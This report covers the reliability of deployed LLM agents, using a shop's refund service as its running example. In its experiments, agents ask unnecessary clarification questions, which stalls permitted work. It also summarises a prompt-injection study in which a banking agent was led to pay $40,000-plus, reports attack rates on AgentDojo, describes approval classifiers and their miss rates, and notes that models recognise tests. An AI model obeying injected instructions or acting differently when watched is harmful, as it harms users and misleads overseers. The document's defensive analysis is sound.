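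A stricter validator also rejects more good outputs, sometimes because its check is too narrow. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) mentions a widely used arithmetic test that looks for "The answer is" followed by a number and marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently. In Iyengar's data on a software-repair agent, filtering a single attempt through a judge lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. In the refund service, a clerk handles rejected records, so a false rejection costs 3 dollars and delays the answer but doesn't lose it.

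The shop could save money by using the judge only on denials, which the business rules hardly check. Suppose the service denies 150 of 1,000 refund requests, 30 of them wrongly. A judge that passes 95% of correct denials (s = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2) would send 30 denials to a clerk, 24 of them wrong. If f were 0.5, the judge would catch only 15 of the 30 wrong denials.

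## What is gained by restricting what the model may decide?

A restriction limits the harm a model can do, however badly it behaves, but it does not make the model choose well among the options that remain. Validators check a choice after the model has made it. A company can also shrink the decision space beforehand, which is the set of answers or actions the surrounding software lets the model choose from. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, rules of this kind prevented most of the errors they targeted. Some hardly reduced the amount of work the system completed, while others stopped it from doing most of its job.

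### Forms of restriction

The refund service already has a fixed list of three actions, which structured decoding can enforce token by token. Suppose the shop now turns the service into an agent that looks up orders, writes to customers and issues payments itself. Its engineers could put these limits into ordinary code around the model:

```
tools available:       look up an order, send a reply, issue a refund
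look up an order:      only orders that belong to the sender of the message
issue a refund:        at most 50 dollars, once per order, to the original card
refund above 50:       wait for a clerk's approval
steps per message:     at most 10
all refunds together:  at most 2,000 dollars a day, then stop
```

The first line is a tool permission. The model cannot delete an order, because the software gives it no tool for doing so. The next two lines limit the arguments, which are the values the model passes to a tool. The shop could restrict the model further with a fixed workflow, in which code sets the sequence of steps and the model carries out only some of them, such as judging whether a message describes damage.

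### A ceiling on harm

If the payment program refuses any automatic refund above 50 dollars, the shop cannot lose more than 50 dollars on one ticket without a clerk's approval. Like the daily cap, this limit holds whatever the model returns, as long as the model has no other way to give money away, such as issuing vouchers.

The cap says nothing about how often the refunds are wrong, however. Ten thousand wrong refunds of 50 dollars cost 500,000 dollars. The shop therefore needs limits on totals and rates as well:

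```
loss over t days ≤ the smaller of (n × c) and (t × D)
```

Here n is the number of refunds, c is the cap on each one and D is the daily cap. With a daily cap of 2,000 dollars, losing 500,000 dollars would take 250 days, and a shop that audits its refunds weekly could lose at most 14,000 dollars between audits. But if fraudsters use up the day's allowance by noon, honest customers have to wait.

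A lot can still go wrong when an agent takes only permitted actions. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), an agent in a simulated bank could pay only people whom the user had named or who already appeared in the transaction history. The material it read contained hidden instructions from an attacker. No money reached the attacker's account in any of 572 test runs. But with one of the two models, the agent followed the attacker's instructions to pay earlier payees in 11 of 140 runs, sending a total of $41,250. Of this, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The rule allowed all these payments because it checked the recipient but not the amount.

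### When the right answer is not on the list

A fixed list causes errors when it lacks the right answer, as with the customer who needed a new kettle. If the list contains only "refund" and "deny", and 30 of every 1,000 customers want a new lid instead of money, the service will get all 30 wrong.

An "escalate" option lets the model send such messages to a clerk. If, as assumed earlier, a review costs 3 dollars and a wrong record costs 40, a message should go to a clerk whenever the chance of a mistake is above 3/40, or 7.5 percent. If the model escalates 24 of the 30 messages about lids and 50 of the other 970, the shop pays 222 dollars for reviews and avoids 960 dollars of errors.

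The option to escalate loses its value if the model uses it too often. *AutoBuddy* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, found that agents stopped to ask a question in 28.9 percent of the tasks they attempted in business systems. The questions were often unnecessary. Agents mistook two separate requests about the same account for conflicting rules and asked which to apply. If the refund service escalated the same share of its 970 ordinary messages, reviews would cost 912 dollars and cancel nearly all of the saving.

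Models seem to have some sense of when to ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks for it more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments.

A catch-all category can hide ordinary cases too. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had to find support tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". It missed a message from a parent who wanted a refund for a purchase that had already arrived. None of these studies compares the same list with and without an option such as "other", so the shop has to make that comparison on its own graded messages. The shop can also have code make some of the decisions, for example by escalating every message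 whose order number it cannot find.

### Fixed workflows and free agents

The usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, which defines workflows as systems directed by code and agents as systems directed by the model. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and reserves agents for open-ended problems where no one can predict how many steps are needed. It also advises developers to start with the simplest design that works.

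A comparison from customer support favours workflows. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, ran 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. One version of the agent received the whole procedure and all the tools in a single long prompt. The other received one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and code chose the next step from the results. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed a call, added one or made one out of order. Otherwise, the score was the share of arguments it got right. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.564 to 0.717 with the workflow, but the gain was uneven:

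| Situation | One long prompt | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

With the long prompt, agents often continued after a failed call or without a detail they needed. The workflow prevented this. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with the workflow, better than GPT-4o without it. These models date from 2024, and agents score higher for keeping to a set sequence, which the workflow enforces. The company behind the study also runs such workflows for its clients.

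Restricting the model can lower its success rate when nobody can write the sequence of steps in advance. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested the same model, Qwen3-Coder, with a fixed series of prompts and as an agent. Two agent programs raised the success rate by 28.6 and 43.4 percentage points on the simplest errors, and by 15.0 and 27.9 points on the most complex. A fixed series presumably has no step for a problem its designer did not foresee.

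Letting a model choose its own steps may bring no benefit on a completely routine task. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared a conventional script with an agent for fetching patients' results from a laboratory's web portal. For patients registered with the laboratory, both logged in, found the patient and downloaded the results every time, but the agent's performance varied more between two rounds of the test. The portal's layout did not change during the study, so the study did not test whether the agent could adapt to a new one.

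The refund service is more like the support conversations and the portal than like research code. Its steps are the same for nearly every message, so the shop loses little by fixing them in advance.

### How errors add up over many steps

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is p^n. Small error rates add up over steps as they do over tokens:

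| Steps | 99% success a step | 99.9% success a step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

A limit of ten steps brings in a person or a check before errors accumulate. It also stops an agent that is stuck in a loop from running up a bill. But if a task needs 30 steps, an agent with a limit of 10 will always leave it unfinished. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) measured success at different limits with two older models. No task succeeded within two rounds of work. Success rose quickly between the third and tenth rounds, and more slowly after that.

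The formula underestimates the success of agents that notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent with 99 percent success at each step repaired half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly would be 61 percent instead of 37. *CAX-Agent* (2026) tested repair in software that automates engineering simulations, with 150 runs for each method. The agent completed 69.3 percent of runs without error recovery, 77.3 percent when fixed rules handled errors and 92.7 percent when a model did. Restricting how an agent responds to errors may therefore cause more failed runs than it prevents.

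The formula can also overestimate success, because one wrong assumption may spoil every later step. Ritchie and colleagues gave models 150 support tasks at a simulated retailer, with no limit on tool calls. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of them. Stronger models mostly handled the tools and plans well and failed because they misread the situation, as with the parent's refund. A step limit would not have corrected such mistakes, though newer models may do better.

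### Rules that check each action

Code can also inspect every action an agent proposes and block those that break a rule. Several teams have tested this on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks and compares the final state of a company's database with the correct one. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbids.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78 percent of one model's failures on the airline tasks left the database wrong without any error message. They wrote four rules that check the database before each change and can block it. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in an experiment they did not repeat. Blocking a bad action can raise the success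 rate because the agent can then look for a permitted solution. On one task, however, the same rule kept blocking the agent, and it failed all five attempts.

The rules varied greatly in quality. The cancellation rule blocked 161 actions, all correctly. It also worked when customers lied about their bookings, because it checked the database instead of relying on what they said. The baggage rule blocked 42 actions, 40 of them wrongly. In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, extra rules did not help. Success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, a difference that could be chance, and a mistake in one of the rules explained most of it.

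Writing rules by hand takes time, so Yu and colleagues had a language model draft them from the written policy. Its draft of "authenticate the user before any action" also blocked the two tools that authenticate users, so no user could have been authenticated. Automatic checks repaired or rejected faulty drafts, and 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline survived. With these in force, violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent of the changes the agent made. The agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but the share of tasks it completed without a violation rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent. In retail, violations fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent, while overall task success stayed about the same. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports better compliance with no loss of task success on the same benchmark.

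The price was much higher on AgentDojo, the benchmark that includes the simulated bank. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of its four settings and measured both the attacks that succeeded and the ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with rules |
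|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Team chat | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |

In team chat, the rules blocked messages to any person or channel that the user had not named. Ordinary requests often require the agent to find the recipient by reading, so a rule of this kind blocks them along with attacks. The shop can predict in the same way which of its own rules will interfere with ordinary requests. Sending refunds only to the original card interferes little, since the card is already on file. Requiring an order number would turn away everyone who writes about "the kettle I bought last week".

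Rules of this kind also cannot make an agent do work it has left out. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, agents broke no prohibitions in 91.2 percent of the 2,640 trials that included them. Most failures on those tasks came from required work that was missing or wrong.

### What human approval adds

Human approval suits actions that are costly or hard to reverse, when a rule cannot determine whether they are right. The calculation above assumed that the clerk doing the 3-dollar review is always right, but recent evidence from programming suggests that people who approve many actions stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests.

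That figure alone is weak evidence, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that checks each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic sells the product that the result favours. The decline within a session should still concern any company that plans to have one clerk approve hundreds of refunds a day.

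People do scrutinise some requests. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. A clerk who sees a few unusual cases will probably review them better than one who confirms every payment.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a way to reduce the number of requests. Tools that only read information run freely. Edits inside the project's folder do too, because programmers can undo them. A classifier examines the rest. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops and hands over to a person. In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

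A classifier that misses some dangerous actions lowers the error rate but does not cap the harm, so the shop would still need its payment caps. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What companies do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, is the most detailed account of deployed agents. It is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot with real users.

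Among the 60 systems for which practitioners reported how many steps the agent ran before a person intervened, 68 percent ran at most ten and 47 percent ran fewer than five. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of work in advance. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, and the model has freedom only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in an isolated test environment. Six teams gave their agents no power to change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live systems and writes reports, but engineers make the repairs.

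Of 31 answers to a question about evaluation methods, 74 percent included human evaluation, about half included a model as a judge, and 42 percent included rules. The paper's abstract says that 74 percent of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but the question allowed several choices, so the figure is the share that used it at all. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers.

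These percentages describe a group that the researchers recruited through their professional networks, a summit and an online course at Berkeley, and a practitioners' meetup, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 68 percent figure. The main results also exclude systems that never reached users, so they cannot show that tight limits made the others succeed. Prototypes in the same survey ran for more steps, perhaps because teams tighten the limits before launch or because loosely controlled systems fail to launch. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues favour the first explanation, which is supported by their interviews, where teams said they limited steps because of the difficulty of the problem, unpredictable planning and slow responses.

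Autonomy has grown in programming since then. In Anthropic's usage data, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40 percent, although they also interrupted it more often. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual approval with the classifier as the default on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, still distinguishes workflows from agents, but the company has moved routine approvals for programmers from people to software.

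Such a change is less evident elsewhere. In Nylas' *The State of Agentic AI in 2026*, a survey by a software vendor, only 4 percent of teams let agents act without any human approval. In Anthropic's February data, nearly half of all tool calls by agents on its API were for software engineering, while customer service accounted for no more than a few percent. None of these sources includes the earlier question about steps, so it is unclear whether the 68 percent has fallen. Programmers can accept looser limits partly because they can test code before using it and restore the old version afterwards, whereas a shop that has paid a fraudster may not get the money back.

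## How consistently do agents behave when a task is repeated?

Many agents succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. Random sampling and small numerical differences on the server make runs diverge. Researchers measure this inconsistency by giving an agent the same task several times and comparing the runs. Payment caps and step limits contain the damage from a bad run, but they don't prevent runs from diverging.

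### Succeeding every time

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out a program that works. Pass^k is more useful for a shop's refund agent, which gets one attempt per customer and may see the same complaint thousands of times.

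An average success rate does not determine pass^k. These three agents all succeed in 90 percent of runs:

| How the successes are spread | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds in 90% of runs | 90% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed in 80% of runs | 90% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, the rest never do | 90% | 90% |

A task with an 80 percent success rate has only a 17 percent chance of eight successes in a row, and averaging that with the 100 percent chance for tasks that always succeed gives the 58 percent. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard. The agent in the last row is the easiest to manage, because the shop can identify the messages that always fail and send them to a clerk. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation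 between runs of one task from differences between tasks.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out how many groups of k runs contain only successes:

```
pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 7 of 10 runs succeed, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 29 percent. Only one group contains no successes, so pass@3 is 99 percent.

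τ-bench is the predecessor of τ²-bench and, like it, scores an agent by the final state of the database, so the agent may take any route. It also checks that the agent told the customer the necessary facts. A language model plays the customer, and each task has only one outcome that the written policy allows. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 percent of runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2 percent, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. The simulated customer also words its messages differently each time, which accounts for some of the variation.

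The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4o. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once and 14 every time. Of the hardest 34 tasks, it solved 11 at least once and 1 every time. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, concludes that one run shows whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

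### Which differences matter

Two runs can differ without either being wrong. A refund agent might look up the delivery date before the price on one run and after it on another, but refund the same 40 dollars both times. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tried to separate harmless differences from harmful ones. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ran 19 tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1. The tasks included scheduling meetings, searching email and valuing an inventory. All ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so they could not cause any of the variation.

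Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. To measure how similar two sequences of tools are, he counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. To compare the arguments of two calls, he divided the number of values they share by the number of distinct values in both. If two calls have four arguments each and differ only in the meeting's title, they share three of five distinct values, so their similarity is 0.6.

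Consistency averaged 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments. The final replies matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time. Consistency for arguments was 0.52 when requests were vague, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and 0.72 when they were clear. Only four tasks were vague, but the result suggests that a company should try clearer instructions before it switches models.

Runs failed more often when their tool sequences differed. Where the sequences were at least 0.90 similar, 90 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61 percent elsewhere. Similarity in the arguments passed to the tools did not correlate significantly with correctness (0.12, compared with 0.32 for the tools themselves), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

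That conclusion goes too far for a payment system. With a sample of this size, the true correlation for arguments could plausibly be about 0.3, close to the figure for tools. Many of the arguments were search terms or message texts, where "Alice" works as well as "alice", but when issuing a refund, a different argument can mean sending 400 dollars instead of 40. The scoring also checked only a few key values.

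Two runs can differ in a harmful way and still reach the same result. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still leave the database in the correct state. The steps an agent takes also affect how much a run costs. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a data-analysis agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request. The shop therefore needs to decide which differences matter before it measures consistency. For refunds, it could compare the action, amount, recipient and any required checks, and ignore the wording and the order of lookups.

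### Disagreement as a warning sign

If a question has one right answer and an agent's runs give different answers, at least one of those answers must be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* measured how well such disagreement predicts wrong answers. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. Each question required facts from several documents, and the study treated a model's most common answer as its answer to the question.

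The study reports an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.62 to 0.78. This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen question it got right, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect warning sign would score 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest figure. Disagreement flagged 64 percent of its errors, but only 24 percent of the flagged questions were errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest, disagreement flagged 54 percent of errors, and 72 percent of the flagged questions were errors. The models' stated confidence worked less well, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 for three models on 100 of the questions, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement.

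A company can run each task three times and accept an answer only if all three runs agree. Under this rule, three of the four models answered 54 to 62 percent of the questions and got 87 to 88 percent of those right, 6 to 14 percentage points more than with a single run. The fourth, Gemini, gained only about one point. Taking the majority answer from the three runs instead added at most 2 points for any model.

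Suppose the refund service behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this test. Running each of 1,000 messages once would produce about 185 wrong records. Requiring three runs to agree would leave about 75 wrong records and send 382 messages to a clerk. If a review still costs 3 dollars and a wrong record 40, the shop would spend about 1,150 dollars on reviews, plus the price of the extra runs, and avoid about 4,400 dollars of errors.

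The model repeats the 75 remaining errors. In the experiment, each model consistently gave the same wrong answer to between 5.5 and 10 percent of the questions. These answers made up 61 percent of Claude's errors but only 25 percent of errors by Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent model. Checking for disagreement between a model's answers therefore catches a smaller share of errors when the model is more consistent.

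*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found consistent error in much newer models. It gives agents multi-stage analytical tasks, some of which require them to depart from the planned course. On those tasks, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents, and the best agent, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, reached only 0.11. The paper reports that the same failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so requiring three runs to agree would do little to stop them. The scores alone don't establish this, because occasional bad luck on every task could also produce a pass^3 of zero.

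Hard questions cause both disagreement and error, which explains part of the link between them. When the study of the four models controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of different action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and almost zero for Claude. The shop can still use disagreement to flag risky messages, but a steadier agent wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

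The two studies also suggest different times to check whether runs agree. Yagubyan found that 60 percent of differences began within the first two tool calls, and recommends comparing only those two calls with a reference run. But in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agreement at the second step predicted correct answers little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. Comparing final answers is more informative, although it takes longer.

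Variation between runs can also mislead a company that is choosing a model. In the study, 29 percent of rankings based on one randomly chosen run per question put the four models in the wrong order. The models' average accuracies were close, at 81.5, 79.6, 73.7 and 72.2 percent, so single-run rankings would be correct more often for models that were further apart.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

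In real use, customers also reword their requests and tools sometimes fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested the effects of both on agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, using 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It scored only the final state, so a reworded task counted as a success if it led to the same booking or order.

Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9 percent) with the original wording, and in 141 of 160 (88.1 percent) with synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The size of the drop is uncertain because all the runs come from the same 20 tasks. The changes also went beyond rewording, since a correction partway through makes a request harder to follow.

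Gupta also made some tool calls time out, hit a rate limit or return incomplete data. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 such faults. A more elaborate agent that reflects on its failures before retrying recovered from 35 of 52. Both models tested are old, and each setting had only two runs per task.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues brought these tests together in the broadest study so far. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability, and derived four dimensions with twelve measures:

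| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
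| Safety | How many tasks involve no rule violation, and how serious the violations are |

They combine the measures as follows:

```
consistency    = average of outcome, action and cost consistency
robustness     = average of (accuracy under a change / normal accuracy), each at most 1
predictability = 1 − average of (stated confidence − result)²
safety         = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity)
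reliability    = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3
```

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent's stated confidence can match its overall success rate without indicating which tasks will fail, so Rabanser and colleagues use AUROC to measure separately how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures. Their overall score also penalises an agent for taking different routes to the same result. They accept that this penalty is unwanted in creative work and suggest leaving the measure out where variety is useful.

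The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. The protocol called for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It also called for five rewordings of each task and a 20 percent chance of injected faults. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

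Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. They differed more in how well they coped with reworded requests, especially on GAIA. The team's explanation is that an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, while a research agent may start a completely different search. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Newer models' stated confidence was more accurate, but on GAIA it was no better at separating wrong answers from right ones. The most common safety violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

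### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

The way they measure consistency partly explains this. Outcome consistency is 1 for a task the agent always fails, so an upgrade that lets it succeed half the time lowers that task's score to 0. The university's results dashboard shows this effect. The first two columns of figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The remaining columns are calculated from these, assuming three runs per task, which fits the published figures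 better than five.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks always solved | Tasks that varied | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

Haiku scores 0.76 mainly because it fails so consistently. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, outcome consistency rose by only 0.03, which corresponds to a single task, but the number of tasks solved every time rose by about half. Measured by pass^k, that is a large gain in reliability. However, the number of unpredictable tasks has barely fallen, which supports the team's claim that consistency needs separate attention. Consistency is also lower on open-ended work. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports that the model's overall consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

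Rabanser and colleagues argue that being highly capable makes a model reliable only when its accuracy is nearly perfect, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the agents with a 90 percent success rate do.

Smaller studies from late 2026 cover newer models, and one found clearly more consistent results with a stronger model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents looked for the causes of software faults in three passes over the same cases. With OpenAI's Luna model, they solved 32 to 36 percent of cases in some passes but not others. With the stronger Sol, 7 to 8 percent of cases had such mixed results. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, so Sol mainly solved the same cases more reliably. One agent's accuracy with Luna ranged from 62 to 76 percent over the three passes.

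Even leading models still perform inconsistently on harder tasks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out a circuit's design by experimenting on its pins. In two runs of 18 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 5 tasks both times and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6. Their scores on the same task differed by about 15 percentage points between runs. With guidance about the circuit's function, the gap fell to 11 points for Astra and 7 for Opus. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max also had small gaps, but only because they scored close to zero in both runs.

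*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time. Measurements of consistency can also be unstable. The study tested one Claude Sonnet configuration in two separate rounds, one with 87 tasks and one with 50 of the same tasks. Results varied between runs on 25 percent of the 87 tasks and 46 percent of the 50. If the 50 had been chosen at random, about 13 should have varied, but 23 did. A company that compares two agents on consistency should therefore repeat the whole comparison before it trusts a small difference.

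## How far can testing and monitoring predict failures in use?

Grading a sample of messages gives a usable estimate of how often common failures occur, as long as the mix of messages and the system stay the same. Rarer failures take far more tests to find. If the refund service handled a million requests a day for a large retailer, even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a day.

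### What a clean test proves

Suppose the shop tests n messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The result is a 95 percent upper bound, meaning that a service with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests.

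| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | 300 | 10,000 |
| Below one in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | 1 |

A shop that launches after 300 clean tests therefore cannot rule out thousands of failures on the first day.

A service also has to fail much less often than the claimed rate to pass reliably. If its true rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has only a 5 percent chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. A service that fails one-tenth as often would pass 74 percent of the time. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the shop would then need 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

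Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. At 3 dollars a review, grading 30,000 answers costs 90,000 dollars. A judge model is cheaper, but if it misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Life-critical aircraft software may need a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

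Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One extrapolates from how quickly testers find and fix faults, but it still needs far too much testing. The other runs several versions written by separate teams. This helps greatly only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates takes the same enormous number of tests. The refund service has an easier target, and each test takes seconds, so its main obstacle is the cost of grading.

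### When the test messages are the wrong ones

The bound assumes that the test messages are a random sample of what the service will receive. Three hundred rewordings of ten complaints do not meet this condition, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle most of the others too.

The mix of messages can also change. Suppose the service fails on 0.1 percent of complaints about damage and 5 percent of disputes about late returns. If disputes make up 10 percent of messages and damage complaints the rest, the overall failure rate is 0.59 percent. If disputes rise to 30 percent after Christmas, it is 1.57 percent, even though the model is the same. A shop that records its test results by type of message can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix, unless the mix includes a type it has never tested. Fraudsters raise the rate further by repeating whatever wording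 works.

Models can often recognise a test, too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It recognised most of the tests from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A good result is harder to trust when the model can recognise the test, although recognising it does not prove that the model behaves differently.

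### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was good or bad, not how close a good answer came to being bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each test message's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a particular bad answer to it. They take the ten messages with the highest probabilities, convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating these scores to how rare such messages are. They then extend the line to make a forecast for a much larger number of messages.

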